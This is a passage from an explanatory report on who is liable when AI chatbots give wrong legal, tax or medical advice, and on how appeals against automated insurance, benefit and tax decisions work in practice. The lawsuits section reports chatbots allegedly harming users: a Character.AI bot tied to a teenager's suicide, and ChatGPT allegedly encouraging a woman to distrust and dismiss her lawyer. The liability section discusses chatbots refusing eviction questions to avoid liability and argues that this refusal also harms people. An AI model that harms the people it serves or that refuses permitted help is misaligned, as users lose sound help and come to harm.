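Colorado's law excludes chatbots that answer questions or make recommendations if nobody has marketed or intended them for use in significant decisions about people and their usage policies prohibit such use. The big general-purpose chatbots can probably meet both conditions. OpenAI's terms, for example, have barred customers from using ChatGPT's output about a person to make decisions about that person's credit, housing or insurance.

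The European Commission takes a stricter view of such policies. According to its draft guidelines, a line in the terms of service doesn't keep a general-purpose system out of the high-risk category if the company's advertising or examples promote high-risk uses. That would still not help the employee, because Article 86 covers decisions by a "deployer", and the Act doesn't count people who use AI for personal purposes as deployers.

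The Commission's examples of high-risk AI include a chatbot that answers a benefits officer's legal questions about a particular application, but not one that answers the same questions for the applicant. A court's public chatbot is also outside the high-risk category, even when it gives people deadlines and explains their options, which is the information the tenant needed. The AI tools that people and their lawyers use to prepare a case are outside it too.

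The reason for the difference is that the applicant can't reject the benefits officer's decision but can ignore a chatbot's advice. That reason is weaker for someone who has no practical way to check the advice, like the tenant, who is free to ignore advice to leave but doesn't know that she should.

### Suing over bad advice

That leaves the older law on misleading promises, carelessness and faulty products. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died, and the airline's chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the cheaper bereavement fare within 90 days. Air Canada didn't allow claims after travel and refused to refund the difference.

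Air Canada argued that the chatbot was in effect a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected that argument. It held that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot and lost money as a result. It also found that Moffatt had no reason to trust one page of the airline's website more than another. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

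The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the tenant's claim would be harder to win than Moffatt's. He asked a company about its own prices, which the company knew, whereas she asked a general-purpose chatbot about a state's eviction law. She would have to show that the chatbot's maker owed her a duty of care and that it was reasonable to rely on a service that warns users about mistakes.

Those warnings can matter in court. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued over a ChatGPT response to a journalist that falsely described him as accused of embezzlement. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because ChatGPT had shown the journalist a warning that its output could be wrong. The case is only a rough guide to disputes about advice, because it concerned defamation and the journalist hadn't believed the claim. But it suggests that a general warning may protect a company more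 than its users, who seem to take little notice of it.

Terms of use are another obstacle. In its terms of December 2024, OpenAI told users outside Europe not to treat output as a substitute for professional advice and capped its liability to them at $100 or the previous 12 months' fees, whichever was greater. If the employee claimed her home office for three years and the IRS charged her a $238 penalty, she could recover at most $100 of it as a free user. If she had paid $20 a month for the previous year, the cap would be $240. Either way, she would first have to prove that OpenAI was liable, which would cost far more than the penalty. Courts won't always enforce such limits, and British law doesn't let a business exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence.

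Consumer protection law is more useful against companies that promise too much. DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", and the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that the company had never tested whether its service worked as well as a human lawyer. Under an order that became final in February 2025, DoNotPay had to pay $193,000, warn past subscribers about the service's limits and stop making such claims without evidence. But a company that promises little is harder to pursue under this law, even if its answers are just as bad.

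### Whether an answer is a product

In many places, someone injured by a faulty product can claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless. A new EU directive extends this to software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, but not purely financial loss. The man could in principle claim under it if a chatbot's answer led him to stay at home with a bleed. It wouldn't cover the employee's tax penalty or the tenant's moving costs.

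Even the man would have difficulty, because courts have traditionally treated information differently from products. In 2021, the CJEU considered an Austrian newspaper column that recommended putting grated horseradish on an aching foot for two to five hours. The author had meant two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. In a 1991 US case, two people needed liver transplants after eating mushrooms they had identified using an encyclopedia, and the court wouldn't apply product liability to the book's contents.

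The new directive keeps the distinction between products and information, and it treats software as a product. A chatbot's answer is both software output and information, so courts will have to decide which matters more.

Claimants in the United States have tried to avoid this problem by challenging the chatbot's design instead of its words. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had formed an attachment to one of its chatbots, killed himself. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let the product liability claims go ahead where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties settled in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective. Adam Raine's parents made similar claims against OpenAI in August 2025 after their son's suicide. The same approach could work for a wrong diagnosis, though neither case was about one.

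A claim that the chatbot's design was defective would probably suit the man better than a claim that its answer was false. In many US states, he would have to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. Google's experiment with SymptomAI provides some evidence of one, because the chatbot was more accurate when it asked questions first. He could argue that a chatbot has a design fault if it names a likely cause of a severe headache without asking how fast the headache came on, even if every sentence in its reply is true. The company would answer that he left out a fact and ignored the chatbot's advice to see a doctor, if it gave any. No court seems to have decided such a case.

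### Practising without a licence

Licensing laws offer a different approach. Most US states make it an offence to practise law or medicine without a licence, but these rules were written for people, and it isn't clear when a chatbot's answer counts as practising. In England, anyone may give general legal advice, so a chatbot that gives it usually breaks no licensing rule.

A lawsuit from March 2026 tests the American rules. Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in a federal court in Illinois over ChatGPT's advice to a woman who had settled a disability claim. The insurer says ChatGPT encouraged her doubts about her lawyer, whom she then dismissed, and helped her file dozens of documents and try to reopen the settlement. It alleges that this was practising law without a licence and wants OpenAI to cover its costs. OpenAI says the complaint has no merit.

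The insurer is suing over advice that someone else received. If it won, the decision might protect opposing parties from many weak filings without giving the tenant any remedy for being given a wrong deadline.

Legislators have mostly targeted chatbots that pose as professionals. Since January 2026, California has barred AI products from using titles or wording that imply a licensed health professional is giving the advice. Illinois went further in August 2025 and banned AI from providing therapy, with fines of up to $10,000. A New York bill, S7263, would have covered more kinds of advice. As introduced in 2025, it made a chatbot's owner liable for answers that would be a crime for an unlicensed person to give. Users could sue for their losses even if the owner had told them they were talking to an AI. In the US Senate, the AI LEAD Act, also introduced in 2025, proposed treating AI systems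 as products and letting people sue over defective ones.

### The case for and against liability

The main argument for liability is that the company can find and fix errors more easily than the user can. It can test thousands of tenancy questions, find out that its chatbot confuses the rules of different states, and correct the fault for everyone. A tenant sees only one answer and can't tell that it is wrong. If she bears the whole loss, the company has less reason to pay for testing. Liability also spreads the cost of errors, because the company can insure itself and charge every subscriber slightly more, whereas a single tenant may lose her home.

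Equal treatment is also an argument for liability. A lawyer who gave the tenant the wrong deadline would be held responsible for the mistake, and arguably a company that competes with lawyers should be too. But the tenant would have paid a lawyer hundreds of dollars, partly for that protection, and she may have paid nothing for the chatbot.

The strongest objection is that people with no one else to ask could lose access to advice. If a company faces large claims over eviction advice, its cheapest response may be to stop answering questions about eviction. Suppose 1,000 tenants ask and its chatbot would answer 950 correctly. Refusing to answer would deprive those 950 of a correct answer in order to protect 50 from a wrong one. Some of the 950 could find help elsewhere, but others would do nothing and miss their deadline.

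Deciding who was at fault would also be hard. Users leave out important facts and then choose what to do with the answer. In the conversations sampled from the Oxford trial, most participants left out important facts at first. The tenant would have to prove that better advice would have let her keep her flat, which depends on whether she could have paid the rent or had another defence.

Making companies pay for every wrong answer would probably do more harm than good, because even excellent chatbots make mistakes and refusing to answer can also harm people. A narrower rule looks better. It could hold a company responsible when it sells a product specifically for legal, tax or medical advice, or when it ignores a known and dangerous fault that it could fix at reasonable cost. This would have little effect on careful, usually accurate general chatbots, but it would still leave many people without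 compensation, probably including the employee.

Some companies already accept limited responsibility by contract. TurboTax, for example, promises to pay any IRS penalty and interest caused by an error in its calculations. That would cover a sum the software got wrong, but not a wrong figure the employee typed in or a home office she wrongly told it she could deduct. Before relying on an answer, a user can check whether the service makes such a promise and what it excludes. A user can also save the conversation, as Moffatt did with a screenshot.

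## Appeals in practice: who appeals, who wins and what human review adds

The man whose insurer refused to pay for his scan can appeal, as can most Americans with private health insurance. These appeals are a good test of whether the right to appeal works, because insurers have to report how many people appeal and how those appeals turn out.

### Appeals per 1,000 refusals

The figures below cover marketplace plans, which people buy for themselves through the federal website HealthCare.gov, and Medicare Advantage plans, which are private insurers' version of Medicare. Medicare is the federal programme mainly for people over 65. The marketplace figures come from KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), and the overall Medicare Advantage figures from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026).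 The last three rows use findings by the US health department's inspector general, reported in HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) and KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026).

| Type of refusal | Appeals per 1,000 refusals | Reversals per 1,000 refusals | Appeals that succeeded |
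|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace, payment for past treatment | 3 | 1 | 37% |
| Medicare Advantage, approval for future treatment | 115 | 93 | 81% |
| The same, nursing facilities only | 180 | 171 | 95% |
| The same, inpatient rehabilitation only | 310 | 133 | 43% |
| The same, long-term care hospitals only | 360 | 130 | 36% |

The first row is based on 262,982 appeals out of about 85 million refusals. KFF reports a success rate of 34%, but its own counts give 37%. At either rate, about one marketplace refusal in 1,000 is successfully appealed to the insurer.

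The figures for the two kinds of insurance differ partly because they count different things. Of the reasons marketplace insurers gave for refusing claims, a quarter were administrative, such as a duplicate claim or missing information, and only 5% were a lack of medical necessity. If a hospital corrects a billing code and files a new claim, the original still counts as refused even if the insurer pays the new one. The Medicare Advantage figures cover treatment that hasn't happened yet, so the patient and the doctor both have a reason to press for it.

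People's own accounts suggest that appeals are much more common. According to the Commonwealth Fund's *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans*, one in five privately insured adults said that in the past year an insurer had refused to cover care a doctor recommended for them or a relative. About half of those refused appealed, according to the American Hospital Association's *Survey finds 1 in 5 privately insured adults reported coverage denials* (2026). The survey and insurers' figures could both be right, because people remember the refusals that mattered to them, while insurers count every rejected claim.

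People who didn't appeal told the Commonwealth Fund they weren't sure they could, or doubted it would make a difference. In a 2023 KFF survey, only 34% of marketplace customers knew they could take a dispute to an independent reviewer. At least 5,881 marketplace appeals reached such a reviewer in 2024, or about 7 for every 100,000 refusals.

### Why the success rate doesn't show how many refusals were wrong

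Insurers reversed 95% of the nursing-facility refusals that patients or their doctors appealed, but nobody appealed 820 of every 1,000 refusals. The share of all refusals that were wrong could therefore be anywhere from about 17%, if all 820 were correct, to 99%, if all 820 were wrong.

The refusals that people appeal are probably wrong more often than the rest, because doctors have more reason to appeal when their records are good and the patient clearly qualifies. A reversal also doesn't always mean the first decision was careless, since the appeal may have supplied a document missing from the original request.

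KFF suggests another explanation, that insurers may reverse refusals to avoid the next stage of appeal. If a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there lowers the plan's public quality rating. Reversing refusals costs insurers little when few people appeal. Traditional Medicare paid an average of $16,000 for a nursing-facility stay in 2023. At that price, an insurer that reverses 171 of 1,000 refusals still avoids paying about $13 million for the 820 that nobody appealed, minus the cost of any care those patients get instead.

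Measuring the true error rate requires re-examining a random sample of refusals, whether or not anyone appealed. For a report published in 2022, the inspector general's reviewers examined a random sample of 250 requests for treatment that large Medicare Advantage insurers had refused in one week of June 2019, and found that 13% met Medicare's coverage rules. More than 80% of appeals succeeded that year, so treating the appeal success rate as the error rate would have overestimated the problem about sixfold. Still, at a 13% error rate, more than 500,000 of the 4.1 million refusals in 2024 would have been wrong.

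A low success rate doesn't prove that refusals are right either, because the insurer judges the first appeal itself. UCSF's *Insurance Appeals* describes a study of genetic tests for cancer in four states, in which independent reviewers overturned nearly a third of the refusals that reached them, even though insurers had generally already upheld those refusals once.

Insurers dispute the criticism. Connole reports that AHIP, their trade association, called the inspector general's nursing-facility report flawed.

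### Insurers' algorithms in court

The inspector general found that one contractor, naviHealth, handled half of the nursing-facility requests. It refused 14% of them, compared with 11% when insurers decided for themselves. When patients appealed naviHealth's refusals, insurers reversed 97% of them. UnitedHealth Group owns naviHealth and uses its software, nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need care.

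Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in 2023, alleging that it used the nH Predict algorithm in place of doctors to end coverage. An investigation by the news site STAT, cited in InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, reported that managers told clinical staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the algorithm predicted. UnitedHealth's side denies that the software makes coverage decisions, and a spokesperson quoted in Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* calls it "a guide" to the care a patient may need.

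UnitedHealth promised in its policy documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, and the patients' surviving claims are that it broke that promise. These claims don't depend on any law about AI. The argument is useful for laypeople because it relies on a document they already have.

The lawsuit has also given the patients access to material that no individual appeal would provide. The *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued in March by the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, required UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' judgement, how much money it was expected to save and what incentives staff had to follow it. The company does not have to hand over the source code, data or medical guidelines behind the software.

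A similar lawsuit concerns Cigna's PxDx system, which compares a patient's diagnosis with the tests and procedures the insurer accepts for it. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* cites a ProPublica investigation that found Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At five minutes each, 300,000 reviews would have taken 25,000 hours instead of about 100. Cigna calls the ProPublica article "misleading and inflammatory" and says the lawsuits misunderstand how the system works.

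Patients can lose such a case before a court considers whether the review was adequate, because they must first show that an algorithm handled their claim. Courthouse News reports that the judge dismissed three of the people suing Cigna because, according to the company, PxDx hadn't evaluated their claims. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* notes that insurers have made the same argument in other cases and that patients find it hard to disprove.

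These lawsuits are also slow. Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by August 2026, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026), and a trial is due in late 2027 at the earliest. Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the case against UnitedHealth should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, four years after it began. A third lawsuit, against Humana, was still going in April 2026, when the parties filed a *Joint Status Report* (2026).

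### Laws that require a clinician to decide

Several states have responded by requiring a human decision. According to Digital Health Insights (2026), nine states had laws on AI in coverage decisions by April 2026. Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) lists those added that year. One of them, a Colorado law separate from the state's general AI act, will prohibit insurers from refusing treatment as medically unnecessary on AI output alone from January 2027. A qualified professional will have to review the refusal.

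How much human review a law requires depends on its wording. Nebraska bars insurers from using AI as the "sole basis" for such a refusal, as the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) explains. An insurer could argue that a doctor who approves the AI's recommendation in a second or two satisfies that rule. Arizona goes further by requiring a medical director to review each such refusal individually and use independent judgement, according to the American Medical Association's *State legislative update*. Texas goes furthest by forbidding automated systems to make a refusal "wholly or partly", although an AI's output may still influence a doctor who has seen it.

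Most of these laws cover only decisions about medical necessity, which account for 5% of the reasons that marketplace insurers gave for denials. None of the laws is likely to apply to plans in which the employer pays workers' medical bills itself and hires an insurer only to process claims. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) explains that federal law shields these plans from most state insurance rules, and that most workers with insurance through their job are in one. If the man is among them, he keeps his federal right to appeal but may not be able to insist that a clinician make the first decision.

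### AI tools that write appeals

Patients can now use AI to write their appeals. Counterforce Health, which Neal Shah co-founded in North Carolina, offers this for free. Claimable charges $50 a case and handles 28 conditions and 90 treatments, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Denials Meet Their Match in AI-Powered Appeals*. To keep its software from inventing sources, Claimable limits it to a selected set of medical studies, insurance law, insurers' policies and earlier appeals.

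The published results come from the organisations themselves. Claimable says about three in four of its users win. In GrepBeat's *Durham-Based Counterforce Health Uses AI to Appeal Insurance Claim Denials* (2025), Counterforce reports a success rate of over 50%, compared with a usual rate of 40%. The ShiftShapers podcast episode *AI Declares War on Denials* gives Counterforce's rate as over 70%. In CityView's *Counterforce Health, an NC-based company, uses AI to fight health insurance denials*, Shah says Counterforce's AI never invents information, which would be unusual for a language model.

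None of these figures measures how much the tools help. Appeal success rates vary from 37% in marketplace plans to 81% in Medicare Advantage, so a tool could reach 75% just by attracting customers whose plans have high success rates. A company that handles appeals for only certain treatments may also have picked ones where appeals usually succeed. A fair test would randomly give some patients the tool and others a standard template, but no such trial seems to have been published.

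The tools could help more by getting more people to appeal than by raising the success rate. Of 1,000 marketplace refusals, people appeal about three and win about one. Raising the success rate from 37% to 50% would add less than half a win. If ten times as many people appealed, and only one in five of the extra appeals succeeded, there would be five or six more wins.

How insurers respond to AI-written appeals is poorly documented. In a regulators' survey that KFF cites, 84% of the 93 companies use AI or other machine learning for some purpose. They could use it to sort appeals, find missing documents or write rejections faster. As good letters become easier to produce, reviewers will learn less about the strength of a case from how well its letter is written. The man's best evidence would still be a hospital record of how fast his headache came on, which an AI tool can't supply even if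 it prompts him to include it.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how a government's automated decisions can stay in force for years even though people can appeal. The scheme needed only division and comparison, not AI. A Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, published its report on the scheme in July 2023.

Australia's working-age benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office usually had only a total for the year or for a period of employment. The scheme spread that total evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

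Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Her annual income is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would count A$1,000 as unreported income in each of the 13 fortnights when she received benefits, and calculate that she owed money back. Averaging works when income is steady all year, but that is rare among people who need benefits for part of the year.

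The scheme also changed who had to find the evidence. Before, an official who noticed a mismatch could ask the employer for pay records. Under Robodebt, the department wrote to the recipient and asked her to confirm or correct the figures, sometimes for jobs she had left more than five years earlier. If she didn't reply or couldn't find her payslips, the system used the average, often with a 10% penalty. The law required the government to have evidence of a debt, but in practice the recipient had to prove that she didn't owe it. Because officials did so much less, reviews rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

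The social services department had received legal advice in 2014 that averaging didn't comply with the law. From March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled repeatedly that an average alone couldn't prove a debt. The department accepted its losses in those cases but kept using averaging. It didn't appeal to the tribunal's higher level, which would have published its decision. Carney's own rulings were unpublished, so others with the same kind of debt had no way to learn of them.

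Going to court didn't work at first either. Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in early 2019, and the government recalculated it as zero, leaving the court with little to decide. The government didn't concede that a debt based on averaging was invalid until November 2019, in a second case, brought by Deanna Amato. The Commonwealth Ombudsman had investigated the scheme in 2017, but its report didn't settle whether averaging was lawful. Holmes found that officials had set out to mislead the Ombudsman.

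A class action followed the individual cases. When the court approved its settlement in 2021, it found that the government had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. The government cancelled the debts, refunded what people had paid and added A$112 million in compensation, less than A$300 a person on average. The Royal Commission later showed how much officials knew, and Holmes called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In September 2025, after those findings, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

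### Automated tax notices

American taxpayers face a milder version of the same problem when an IRS computer finds what the agency calls a math error. The IRS changes the return and sends a notice. Math errors include mismatched Social Security numbers as well as wrong sums. If the taxpayer objects within 60 days, the IRS must reverse the change and follow its normal procedure if it still disagrees. Taxpayers who don't respond lose the chance to dispute the change in Tax Court before paying.

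The National Taxpayer Advocate, an independent office within the IRS, studied notices of changes the IRS had made to returns for 2009 over dependants' identification numbers. The IRS later reversed at least part of its change in 55% of cases. In a sample of the changes that stood, the office found that the IRS could have resolved 56% in the taxpayer's favour using information it already had. The office estimated that about 40,000 people lost money they were entitled to.

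In this case, the decisions that stood were wrong about as often as those the IRS reversed. In Medicare Advantage, by contrast, the random sample suggests that the share of all refusals that are wrong is much lower than the share of appeals that succeed. So nobody can tell whether unchallenged decisions are mostly right or mostly wrong without examining some of them.

Many people don't object because they don't know they can. In 2021, the IRS sent millions of notices about pandemic payments without stating the 60-day deadline for objecting. A 2025 law now requires such notices to identify the error and state the deadline.

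Having a representative also seems to help. A 2007 study by the same office covered audits of the earned income tax credit, a payment for low-paid workers. In those audits, 41% of people with a representative kept the full credit, compared with 23% of those without one. Representation may explain only part of the gap, because people with stronger cases may have been more likely to find a representative.

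### When human review changes a decision

People who appeal are usually promised that a person will review the decision, but human reviewers often leave a computer's decisions unchanged. In Poland, a system introduced in 2014 used a short questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Job centre staff could change the result, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish rights group, found that they did so in only 0.58% of cases. Few people would expect a short questionnaire to be right nearly every time, though it might have been.

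Reviewers can do better when they have information that the computer lacks. In 2020, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied a child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania, where software scored the risk to each child. A technical fault had made some of the scores wrong. The staff didn't know this, but they were less likely to follow a wrong score than a correct one. They could compare the score with the caller's account and the family's records.

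This may explain why adding a second reviewer isn't enough. In the data that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, a second person who settled disagreements between a human and an AI was hardly better than the first at telling right advice from wrong. An appeal has a better chance if it gives the reviewer a new fact, such as a missing test result, than if the reviewer only reconsiders the same file.

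Reviewers also need time and a reason to look for mistakes. A doctor who has 1.2 seconds can't read a medical record, and a manager who must keep stays within 1% of a prediction has a reason to agree with it. Automatic independent review in Medicare Advantage creates the opposite incentive. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that large Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67% of the standard refusals that people appealed in 2025. Marketplace insurers, whose customers must request an outside review themselves, reversed 43%. The inspector general has suggested that the prospect of outside review makes insurers examine appeals more closely. It may also make them reverse refusals just to avoid that review, which helps patients even if nobody reads their files properly.

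### Explanations that give grounds for appeal

There is little direct evidence on whether explanations help laypeople find good grounds for appeal. Most experiments measure whether a decision feels fair. In one experiment by Mireia Yurrita and colleagues (2023), 267 people judged automated loan decisions. Explanations made people feel better informed and a chance to contest made the process seem fairer, while human oversight had no detectable effect. An explanation can satisfy someone without revealing a mistake, and may even discourage them from appealing.

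Explaining how different data would have changed the result, as the EU court suggested, should help more because it identifies a fact the person can correct. "Not medically necessary" doesn't give the man a fact to correct, and many refusals are even vaguer. Marketplace insurers gave "other" as the reason in 36% of cases, more than any named category.

Patients can learn more by asking for their claim file, the records the insurer used to make its decision. ProPublica's *Find Out Why Health Insurance Denied Your Claim* offers a free tool that writes the request, which the insurer should answer within 30 days. Some patients told ProPublica they got refusals overturned after obtaining recordings of calls in which the insurer's staff had introduced errors into their case. We can't infer a success rate from these cases, but they show that a layperson can win on facts without arguing about medicine.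 The man should ask for the file before he writes his appeal, because he normally has 180 days to appeal.

### Individual appeals and collective routes

The main advantage of an individual appeal is speed. A patient waiting in hospital for a nursing-facility place needs an answer within days, and a class action that reaches trial after four years can offer only money. Appeals are also well suited to correcting factual mistakes about one person. An auditor reviewing thousands of refusals would not know that the man's pain peaked within a minute unless someone had written it down.

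Individual appeals work badly when the mistake is in the system's rule. Dividing by 26 was wrong for the same reason in every Robodebt case, yet each person had to discover the error, gather payslips and argue the point from the beginning. An organisation can also keep a faulty rule by conceding the cases of the few who object, as the Australian government did for more than two years after the first tribunal rulings.

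Audits avoid that problem because they don't rely on anyone to complain. A random sample of 400 refusals is enough to estimate an error rate of 13% to within about three percentage points, however many refusals there are. Some states also give regulators access to the systems. Maryland, for example, lets them inspect and audit AI tools that insurers use to review treatment, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department. But an auditor usually can't order a remedy. Medicare's managers neither accepted nor rejected the inspector general's recommendation to find out why insurers reverse so many nursing-facility refusals.

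An ombudsman can take complaints for free and look for patterns in them. Australia's ombudsman was misled, but Poland's human rights commissioner, who has a similar role, challenged the system for profiling unemployed people in the Constitutional Tribunal. The tribunal ruled against the system in 2018, and the government abandoned it the following year. An ombudsman's success may therefore depend on the power to go to court or force officials to hand over documents.

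Class actions and lawsuits by regulators can compensate people who never complained. In a case described by KFF, the US labour department accused a large claims administrator of refusing claims in bulk without considering each one, and the settlement created a fund for the patients. The disadvantages are delay, legal costs and small payments, as the first Robodebt settlement showed.

Using one route doesn't usually rule out the others. The man can appeal to get his scan paid for and also complain to the regulator that oversees his plan. The complaint is unlikely to speed up his own case, but if the insurer's system rejects every scan that finds nothing wrong, fifty such complaints would give the regulator a reason to audit the system.
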